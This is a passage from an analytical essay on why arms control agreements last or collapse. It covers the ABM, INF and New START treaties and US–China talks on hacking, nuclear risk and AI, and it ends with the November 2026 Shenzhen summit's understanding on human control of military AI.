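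A second difference is that some of the pressure on the treaty came from a country that wasn't a party to it. North Korean missiles changed what the United States lost by staying in the treaty without changing what Russia could do. Unlike the London naval treaty, the ABM Treaty had no automatic adjustment for outside threats, so the United States needed Russia's consent to adjust it.

Moscow withheld its consent to amend the ABM Treaty largely because of distrust. Russian officials suspected that the United States was using the states newly acquiring missiles as a pretext for abandoning the treaty. They also saw the treaty as linked to the agreements on offensive arms, and warned in 1999 that a national missile defence would endanger both. A commitment problem made their suspicion reasonable, because the United States could expand a small system once the radars and bases existed, and Washington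 could not easily bind a later president not to do so. Greater trust might have made an amendment possible, though it would not have removed the North Korean missiles.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin proposed an alternative, a joint American and Russian defence system, and officials from both countries began to explore it. The Clinton administration dropped the talks even though Russia was still interested. It is hard to know whether the talks would have succeeded, as neither side had shown that it would share sensitive technology.

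American domestic politics explains the timing of the US withdrawal better than power does. Russia was already weak when Clinton tried to amend the treaty, and the missile states were already developing their weapons, but he did not withdraw. The main change in 2001 was in Washington, where the new president saw missile defence as a central aim of security policy. Many Republicans had come to think that the treaty no longer served the United States, and Democrats had largely stopped opposing a national defence. As in Japan in 1934, a faction that had long disliked the limits gained control of policy.

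The technology was less ready than this argument for leaving the treaty implied. The United States had only five interceptors in Alaska by December 2004, and specialists disputed whether they would work. If the Bush administration had cared only about a few North Korean missiles, it might have waited longer or accepted a narrow amendment. But it also wanted to develop defences without Russian consent, which no revised limit would have allowed.

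Domestic politics does not fully explain why the United States left the ABM Treaty. Laird and Packard had wanted an American lead in missile defence since 1969, and Reagan did too, but neither the Nixon nor the Reagan administration withdrew. Opponents of the treaty had a much weaker case as long as the Soviet Union could answer American defences with thousands of additional warheads. That strategic basis for the treaty had largely disappeared by 2001, and Clinton's attempt to amend it shows that the old terms had become a problem for Democrats too. The shift in power made the treaty vulnerable, and party politics largely decided when the United States left and how little it tried to save the limits.

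The two cases show that restraint can continue after trust collapses, and that good relations do not preserve a treaty that has lost its strategic basis. Reagan distrusted the Soviet Union but observed the SALT II limits for years while the Soviets could respond to an American build-up. Bush got on well with Putin but withdrew from the ABM Treaty, when he had much less to fear from a Russian response. Fear of retaliation fits most of this record better than the state of political relations does. It does not explain why the United States broke the SALT II ceiling in 1986, when the Soviet Union could still have built more missiles.

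## The INF Treaty and New START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and New START, signed in 2010, let each side send inspectors to the other's missile bases, which SALT II and the ABM Treaty had not. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Russia shut out inspectors under New START but promised to keep to the treaty's limits, and it seems to have roughly done so until the treaty expired in February 2026. In both cases American officials also complained about China, which had signed neither treaty.

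### Doubt as an opening for arms control

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival, which political scientists usually treat as an obstacle to agreement, can also make agreement possible. She focuses on uncertainty caused by political upheaval inside the rival state, such as a new leader, a new cabinet or public unrest. Foreign governments can see the change but often cannot tell whether it makes the rival's new leaders more or less likely to cheat.

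Vaynman calls the two resulting paths to an agreement hedging and risking. States that had relied on informal trust hedge by adding light reporting, while states that had expected cheating take a risk on an agreement with intrusive monitoring. Either path can follow from a partial change of mind. A government that was 90 percent sure its rival would cheat may now be 55 percent sure, so it still thinks cheating is more likely than not.

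The payoffs used earlier for the trust threshold (R is 4, T is 3, P is 2 and S is 0) can illustrate both paths. Suppose light reporting places a burden of 0.1 on a state and raises S to 1.2, while inspections place a burden of 0.3 and raise S to 1.9. These burdens include the loss of any secrets that the monitoring gives away.

| Chance that the rival holds back | Restraint, no monitoring | Restraint, light reporting | Restraint, inspections | Arming | Best choice |
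|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.80 | 3.76 | 3.60 | 2.95 | Informal restraint |
| 0.75 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.18 | 2.75 | Light reporting |
| 0.45 | 1.80 | 2.36 | 2.55 | 2.45 | Inspections |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.38 | 1.81 | 2.10 | Arming |

A state whose trust falls from 0.95 to 0.75 now wants a written agreement. A state whose trust rises from 0.10 to 0.45 also wants one, but light reporting would not protect it enough. With these numbers, inspections make restraint worthwhile once trust passes about 0.36.

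### How the INF Treaty became possible

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit Western Europe from deep inside Soviet territory. NATO decided in 1979 to station new American missiles in Europe unless negotiations removed the need for them. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have any missiles of this kind. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, traces the proposal to Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, and says that hawkish administrations sometimes have to appear to pursue arms control so Congress will pay for new weapons. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive.

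Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and soon replaced many senior officials, including Gromyko, who had been foreign minister for 28 years. American officials had long expected Soviet cheating, and the radar at Krasnoyarsk seemed to confirm it. They now had reason to doubt this, but not yet to trust Moscow. At the Miami meeting in September 1987, three months before the signing, Reagan's advisers were still divided, and their main question was how much verification to demand. This closely fits the risking path.

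The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors checked the declared numbers at each base and then watched the destruction. For thirteen years they could also visit declared sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first, then 15 and finally 10. Each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants. The American team at Votkinsk checked what left the Soviet plant, because it still made a permitted long-range missile, part of which looked much like part of the banned SS-20.

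Even these inspectors could not go everywhere. In the summer of 1987 the United States dropped its demand to search any suspect site, largely because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American weapons plants and intelligence facilities. The narrower rules were easier to accept because the ban was total, so a single sighting of a banned missile would prove a violation. A state that hid some missiles also could not test them or train crews without risking discovery.

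The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) reports that senators first demanded the entire negotiating record, and that officials feared the 1988 election would delay the vote until 1989. A Reagan–Gorbachev summit in Moscow at the end of May 1988 forced the Senate to act.

Vaynman's explanation has to account for two earlier changes of Soviet leader, to Yuri Andropov in November 1982 and to Konstantin Chernenko in February 1984. The talks collapsed between those dates. Vaynman distinguishes Gorbachev's arrival from these successions, which is reasonable because Andropov and Chernenko had both spent years in Brezhnev's leadership and gave outsiders little reason to expect a new policy. But then a change of leader was not enough by itself, and what foreigners could see of the new leader also mattered. This brings the argument closer to one about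 growing trust. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) gives an account of this kind, in which the two sides had to accept some vulnerability to make the treaty.

Relative power also helps to explain why Soviet leaders accepted the zero option in 1987 after first refusing it. In 1981 the United States offered to cancel missiles that had not yet reached Europe if Moscow scrapped missiles it already had. By 1987 the American missiles were in place, and some could hit Soviet territory within minutes, so the same terms gave Moscow much more. Vaynman's argument is a more convincing explanation than relative power for why both governments also accepted so many foreign inspectors.

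### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in May 2001, after which the United States could verify Russian compliance only by national technical means. In July 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile at a range the treaty prohibited. American officials identified the missile in late 2017 as the 9M729.

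Their account of the violation depends on a treaty exception that let a party test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then tested the same missile over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Either test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

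Russia said that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it invited foreign military attachés to see the missile's container and launcher, but American officials stayed away and said that such a display could not prove the range. Russia also charged that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, that target missiles used in defence tests were really intermediate-range missiles, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. Washington rejected all three charges. The one about the launchers had some technical basis. In August 2019, about two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a land-based launcher of the same family, though it said that the system in Romania was configured differently.

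President Donald Trump had announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty. In December his Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Russia did not destroy the missiles, the United States gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### Cheating or China?

China was not a party to the INF Treaty, so it was free to build the missiles that the treaty denied to the United States and Russia. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who led American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, about 95 percent of which would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. This was a power shift involving a country outside the treaty, like North Korea's missiles in the ABM case but on a much larger scale.

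Several facts suggest that China mattered to the American decision to leave the INF Treaty. Trump said he wanted China included in any new arrangement. John Bolton, his national security adviser, had argued for leaving since 2011, citing China's missiles. Washington did not publicly accuse Russia of cheating until 2014. In 2024 the US Army took a launcher for missiles the treaty had banned to an exercise in the Philippines.

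But the Obama administration had faced much the same Chinese force and kept the treaty. The United States could also threaten Chinese targets with missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed, so its need for land-based ones was disputable. In December 2018, NATO's members endorsed the finding that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the treaty. Without that missile, an American exit would have badly divided the alliance.

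The 9M729 changed the military balance only slightly, because Russia could already strike Europe from ships and aircraft. It mattered more as evidence about Russian intentions. Yet Washington stayed in the treaty for five years after first accusing Russia of a violation, so the loss of trust did not lead directly to the exit. Pompeo's ultimatum is weak evidence of whether full Russian compliance would have kept the United States in, because it came six weeks after Trump's announcement and partly at the request of European allies. The violation and China's build-up probably both contributed to the exit, and the arrival of an administration that already disliked the treaty determined when it happened.

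China's missiles may also help to explain the cheating. Perkovich argues that if the military balance shifts after two states sign an agreement, the disadvantaged state has a motive to cheat or withdraw, and he suggests that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. Russian leaders had complained for years that neighbours were building missiles that Russia could not have. In 2007 Moscow and Washington jointly invited other countries to join the ban, but no other missile power did. On this reading, Russia cheated in response to a power shift, and the cheating then changed American beliefs. An account that began in 2014 would include only the change in beliefs. Russian leaders never admitted the violation, so it is unknown how much their neighbours' missiles influenced them.

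Perkovich also notes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He thinks cheating may be less risky for a state without competing parties or a free press. The same shift in power could therefore lead one government to break a treaty secretly and another to leave it openly.

An INF Treaty that exempted Asia might have coped better with China, because it would have given both sides some room to respond. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev provisionally agreed that each side could keep 100 intermediate-range warheads outside Europe, which would have left the Soviet Union with some in Asia. In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban instead. The ban was easier to verify than an exemption would have been, since mobile missiles can be moved from one continent to the other and a permitted force would have made hidden missiles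 harder to recognize.

### New START loses its inspectors

New START took effect in February 2011 and gave each side seven years to meet its limits. The first data exchange, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, shows that the two countries had very different amounts to cut.

| Category | Limit | United States, February 2011 | Russia, February 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
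| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, so outside estimates of about 1,700 deployed warheads per side do not imply a violation.

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Ten could be at bases for deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. The other eight covered sites for non-deployed weapons. The two governments also exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. The treaty survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, and both sides met the limits on time in February 2018. In February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, they extended it for five years.

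The two countries agreed to stop inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused and said that Western sanctions on travel put its own inspectors at a disadvantage. That November it called off a meeting of the treaty's commission. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, which also ended the data exchanges, but his government promised to keep to the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* reports that the State Department called the suspension "legally invalid" and that the United States took countermeasures, withholding its own data and denying Russia inspections of American bases.

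Putin gave several reasons. According to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), he said the two sides had signed earlier treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts that he also objected to American inspections of Russian nuclear sites while NATO governments sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base in December 2022, and Putin accused the West of helping with the attack.

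Putin's conditions for returning to New START point more clearly to issue linkage than to the transparency–security trade-off that Iraq faced. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* says he demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks. He did not ask for less intrusive inspections, as a government worried mainly about secrets might have done. The drones had also reached the bomber base without help from treaty inspections, which had stopped more than two years earlier.

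### Did the numbers hold?

In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. After that, the United States had to estimate the number. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control specialists, says that satellites and other national technical means can probably check the limits of 700 and 800 on missiles, launchers and bombers. The warhead limit is much harder to check, because satellite images can show a silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside.

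The State Department (2025) therefore could not determine whether Russia had stayed within 1,550 warheads throughout 2024, but it had high confidence that there was no large-scale activity above the limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, the same assessment found that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may at times have exceeded it by a small number. NTI, an American nuclear security organization, notes that three reports in a row failed to confirm compliance with the warhead limit, but none detected a breakout.

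Both countries thus seem to have shown restraint for nearly six years without inspections, including about three after Russia suspended its participation. Reciprocity is again a likely reason, since each government had spare warheads and missiles with room to carry them, and could have answered a visible build-up with its own. The size of the two arsenals also made the loss of inspections easier for Washington to tolerate, because a small hidden excess would have changed little.

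Russia also had to do little to meet the limits. It was already below two of the three limits when the treaty began, with 179 fewer deployed missiles and bombers than allowed. The treaty could also last only until February 2026. A stricter agreement, or one on weapons that a state could multiply in secret, might not have lasted nearly six years without inspectors.

### The arithmetic of three nuclear powers

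New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that Washington never responded, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

American officials mainly gave China as the reason. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). He also objected that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Trump called the treaty a bad deal and said Russia was "grossly" violating it. This fairly described Russia's refusal of inspections, but not American intelligence findings on the number of weapons.

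China had between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006 and more than 600 in 2026, according to SIPRI figures cited by RTVE, and may have about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia still have roughly 4,000 each. Perkovich says Washington thinks it must be able to deter and defeat Russia and China together, while each of them has to deter only the United States and its allies.

If the United States insists on having at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on at least as many as the United States, no set of limits can satisfy both unless China has none. Russia's demand to count British and French weapons makes the problem worse, because Russia would then need more warheads than the United States.

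Governments can escape this arithmetic by giving up one of the demands. The United States might decide that it needs only enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, and that number does not rise one for one with its enemies' arsenals. The London naval treaty of 1930 at least let its parties adjust their limits in response to an outside threat. New START and the INF Treaty had no such procedure.

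The growth of China's arsenal explains why Washington did not want another ten-year treaty with Russia alone. It does less to explain why Washington refused Russia's one-year offer, since China could not have come close to either country's arsenal in that time. An early end to the limits might even hurt the United States. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, told the Armed Services Committee that Russia could load extra warheads onto existing missiles faster than the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Russia's offer did not include the return of inspectors. An American government that trusted Russia more might have accepted the offer anyway, so distrust probably played some part alongside China and Trump's dislike of the treaty.

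### After the limits expired

American and Russian negotiators discussed nuclear arms in Abu Dhabi the week New START ended, and restored a high-level military channel closed since 2021. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said both sides saw the need for early talks. Axios reported that they had also considered observing the treaty's limits informally for at least six months. But Peskov told reporters he could hardly imagine an informal extension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Later that month a State Department official said he knew of no such understanding, Antiwar.com reported in *State Department Official*. Russia still said it would keep to the old limits if the United States did.

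The talks did not follow. In August, six months after the expiry, a source told Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no sense in making further proposals. Peskov said on 28 September that negotiations should have begun "yesterday", because any replacement would take a long time to work out (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

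On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no specific measures, and an analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) said China had avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told Interfax that the statement might be a starting point, but he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with Washington alone or among all three powers. He added that Russia would not discuss nuclear risks separately from the other factors that affect strategic stability, including new military technologies.

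## US–China talks on hacking, nuclear risk and AI, 2015 to 2026

The United States and China have never had a treaty with each other that limits their forces. Their cooperation on security consists of public promises and regular talks, which either government can drop in a day. The record is therefore weak evidence of how a demanding agreement ends, but it is the closest guide to what might happen to the new talks on AI.

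### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber security. In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order allowing sanctions for hacking. In August, American officials told reporters they were preparing to use it against Chinese firms. Xi, who was due in Washington the next month, sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, ahead to negotiate.

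On 25 September 2015 the two presidents promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, to hold ministerial talks on cybercrime twice a year, and to set up a hotline for complaints that lower officials could not settle. The pledge did not cover spying for national security, so it did not forbid another theft like the recent one from the US government's personnel office, in which hackers whom American officials linked to China took the records of more than 21 million people.

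American officials did not trust the promise. Four days after the announcement, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that he was not optimistic about it.

*Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, gives the best-known count of intrusions. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. These groups had about 60 network compromises under way in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it to Xi's reorganization of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the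 three weeks after the pledge.

Such counts include only detected intrusions. China moved much of this hacking from the military to its civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally more careful. Better concealment may therefore explain some of the fall.

The Trump administration and China reaffirmed the pledge in October 2017, but in March 2018 the US Trade Representative cited continuing cyber theft in its case for tariffs on Chinese goods. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though he accepted that attacks had dropped dramatically after 2015. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men over a hacking campaign that had reached more than 45 American technology companies. American officials said the campaign violated the pledge, but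 neither government ever renounced it.

The threat of sanctions explains this outcome better than a shift in beliefs or relative power. Washington expected cheating from the start, and relative power did not change suddenly between 2015 and 2018. Beijing made the promise when sanctions seemed close and it wanted a successful state visit. By mid-2018 the United States was imposing tariffs anyway, for several reasons besides hacking, so China had less to gain from holding back. The order of events does not settle the matter, since some of the hacking covered by the December charges had started before the tariffs and even before the pledge. Chinese reorganization may also have produced a temporary lull that Washington mistook for compliance.

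### The channels Beijing suspended

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China claims the island as its territory and had warned against the visit. On 5 August its foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields.

In July 2024 Beijing also suspended talks on nuclear arms control, which the two countries had held only once, in November 2023. The foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan.

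| Talks or cooperation | Broken off | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | August 2022 | After Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022 |
| Counternarcotics | August 2022 | January 2024 |
| Defence policy | August 2022 | January 2024 |
| Military safety at sea | August 2022 | April 2024 |
| Talks between regional commanders | August 2022 | September 2024 |
| Nuclear arms control | July 2024 | Not before Joe Biden left office in January 2025 |

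These breaks look like issue linkage. Each time, Beijing cited a grievance about Taiwan and did not accuse the United States of breaking any rule of the talks. The military balance did not change in the three days between Pelosi's arrival in Taiwan and the announcement. Beijing was also selective about what it stopped. Two months after it suspended the nuclear talks, a Chinese regional commander spoke to his American counterpart for the first time since 2022, and China gave Washington advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. Beijing would hardly have given that notice if it had concluded that nuclear restraint was pointless.

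Chinese leaders may also have seen Pelosi's visit as evidence that Washington was moving towards supporting Taiwan's independence, which would be a belief shift. But most of the talks resumed within about two years, although the dispute over Taiwan continued, so any such shift either did not last or had little effect on the talks.

Power matters more in the nuclear case. China's arsenal was growing but still far smaller than the American one. American officials complained that their Chinese counterparts had not responded substantively to proposals for reducing risks. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has argued that Beijing is wary of arms control with a stronger state because it expects limits and openness to preserve that state's advantage. On this view, Beijing may have suspended the talks in July 2024 because of Taiwan,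 but been willing to lose them because the imbalance meant they offered China little.

The military channels also had a poor record in crises. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The telephone link still worked, but Beijing treated answering it as a concession. The Chinese defence ministry said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

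### Why engagement gave way to rivalry

These quarrels were part of a larger change in US policy toward China. From the 1970s until the 2010s, the United States encouraged trade and official contact with China, a policy known as engagement. The 2017 US National Security Strategy listed China among the powers that wanted to overturn the existing order. Scholars' explanations for this change match the two models.

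In *Getting China Wrong* (2022), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg argues that American leaders wrongly expected trade to make China more liberal at home and more content abroad, and underestimated the Chinese Communist Party's ambitions and its determination to keep control. In his account, Washington's beliefs about the party's aims changed more than the aims themselves, and became more accurate.

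In *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021), Mearsheimer explains the rivalry in terms of power. He argues that a China that grew rich enough would try to dominate Asia whatever its political system, and that the United States would try to stop it. He therefore considers engagement a grave mistake, because it helped a future rival grow. At market exchange rates, China's economy grew from about 12 percent of the size of the American economy in 2000 to about three quarters in 2021.

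The same figures also count against explaining the rivalry by power alone. By 2024 China's economy had fallen back to less than two thirds the size of America's, yet the rivalry did not ease. If states respond to power, Mearsheimer must also explain why Washington helped China for so long. He blames liberal illusions after the Cold War, so beliefs explain much of US policy in his account too, at least until the 2010s.

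In *The Failures of the "Failure of Engagement" with China* (2019), Alastair Iain Johnston argues that many critics of engagement misdescribe its purpose. American officials mostly hoped to draw China into international institutions and moderate its conduct abroad, and democracy was at best a distant hope. Johnston also denies that there is a single international order for China to accept or reject, since China supports some sets of rules much more than others. If he is right, engagement partly succeeded, and its "failure" cannot have changed American minds. China's growth and American domestic politics become more likely causes.

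Friedberg's account best fits the timing of the change, because American opinion hardened after Xi took power in 2012 and tightened party control. But the same conduct by a much smaller country would have caused far less alarm. Johnston's objection suggests judging a narrow dialogue such as the AI talks by whether it changes how each government handles a particular risk, rather than by whether it makes the other side friendlier.

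### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent diplomats and White House staff, and the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese delegation. They issued no joint statement. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology.

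The American delegation wanted to discuss dangerous uses of AI, while the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss access to chips, which Washington had restricted since October 2022. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi reached one specific understanding, at Lima in November 2024. Both governments' accounts of the meeting affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement created no inspections or further talks. Neither country had said that it planned to let a machine launch a nuclear weapon, so each was probably ruling out something it did not want to do. The statement is therefore weak evidence of trust, though it gave later negotiators agreed wording to build on.

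### A new dialogue in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The first summit led to a Board of Trade, a body for negotiating tariff cuts. The two meetings also produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during the eighth round of trade consultations, just before Xi's visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), called this the first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism". That description excluded the Geneva meeting, which had taken place under different officials. Washington had proposed an alert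 system for AI incidents that threaten national security, and Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line", according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

In a fact sheet quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House said the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". It also announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, without saying what would count as an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

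The two governments' accounts also used different names. The fact sheet said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The difference does not matter much in itself, but it may mean that the governments also disagree about what the talks should cover.

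Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, soon wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. China, by contrast, had asked in Geneva for the United Nations to take a leading role.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, and that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. His remarks were the most concrete official description of the talks so far. By sharing test methods, each side would also learn something about the other's systems that it would not learn through a hotline.

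### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Bessent did not expect competition over AI to affect the understanding.

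If Bessent described the agreement accurately, it went well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account based on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI risks and for AI that "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military operations.

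| Meeting | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Objection to American restrictions, and a central role for the UN |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | A first AI dialogue within the trade consultations |
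| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, and no autonomy for major actions | AI under human control, with no mention of the military |

Bessent's two phrases also differ in scope. A rule that humans take part in any military decision would cover a drone choosing a single target, while a rule about major military actions might require only that a commander approve the operation as a whole. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of which is meant and notes that the administration has not answered it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

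Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the missing detail matters because the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations and seldom overrule them, even though a human would still be formally involved.

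According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump said at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails were. He also said at the press conference that "whoever wins SI wins".

The White House had promised another exchange by November. In September the two teams agreed to meet again in the last quarter of the year, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026), reported that they had settled on 27 November. Officials used the trade consultations to prepare, meeting in person and online to set the agenda and decide who would take part. No account of the results seems to have appeared by 28 November. The two governments might also count the leaders' own conversation at the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. By late November they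 had published no definition of an incident and no procedure for reporting one.

### The balance in late 2026

How durable the talks are depends partly on how each government sees its position relative to the other's. The United States was ahead by most measures, but the size of its lead varied widely from one measure to another.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from about four to fourteen months. That average does not show the exact gap in November 2026, and test scores may hide differences in how well models perform real work. Still, a lag of this kind is short compared with the years a navy once needed to match a new battleship.

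The American lead in computing power was much larger. In May 2025 Epoch put about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China, though its data covered only a minority of all such machines. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, so a machine's location doesn't always show who uses it. China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024. If it learns to make good chips in large numbers, it will probably have less trouble powering them than the United States.

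The US government has changed its policy several times on which chips can be sold to China. In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, which was one generation behind the best chip made by the American company Nvidia. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few because China was building its own industry, which he judged "probably many years behind". He had an interest in saying this because it supports his government's export policy. Trump told Fox News that the United States might sell China the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

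On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can use. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the company is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

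The United States limits China's access to chips while discussing AI safety with it. Bessent regards the two policies as compatible, since keeping a human role in military decisions does not slow either country's research. A Chinese official might reasonably see the chip rule as better evidence of American aims than the dialogue, because the United States loses sales by enforcing the rule but loses almost nothing by talking.

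### What an incident channel could do

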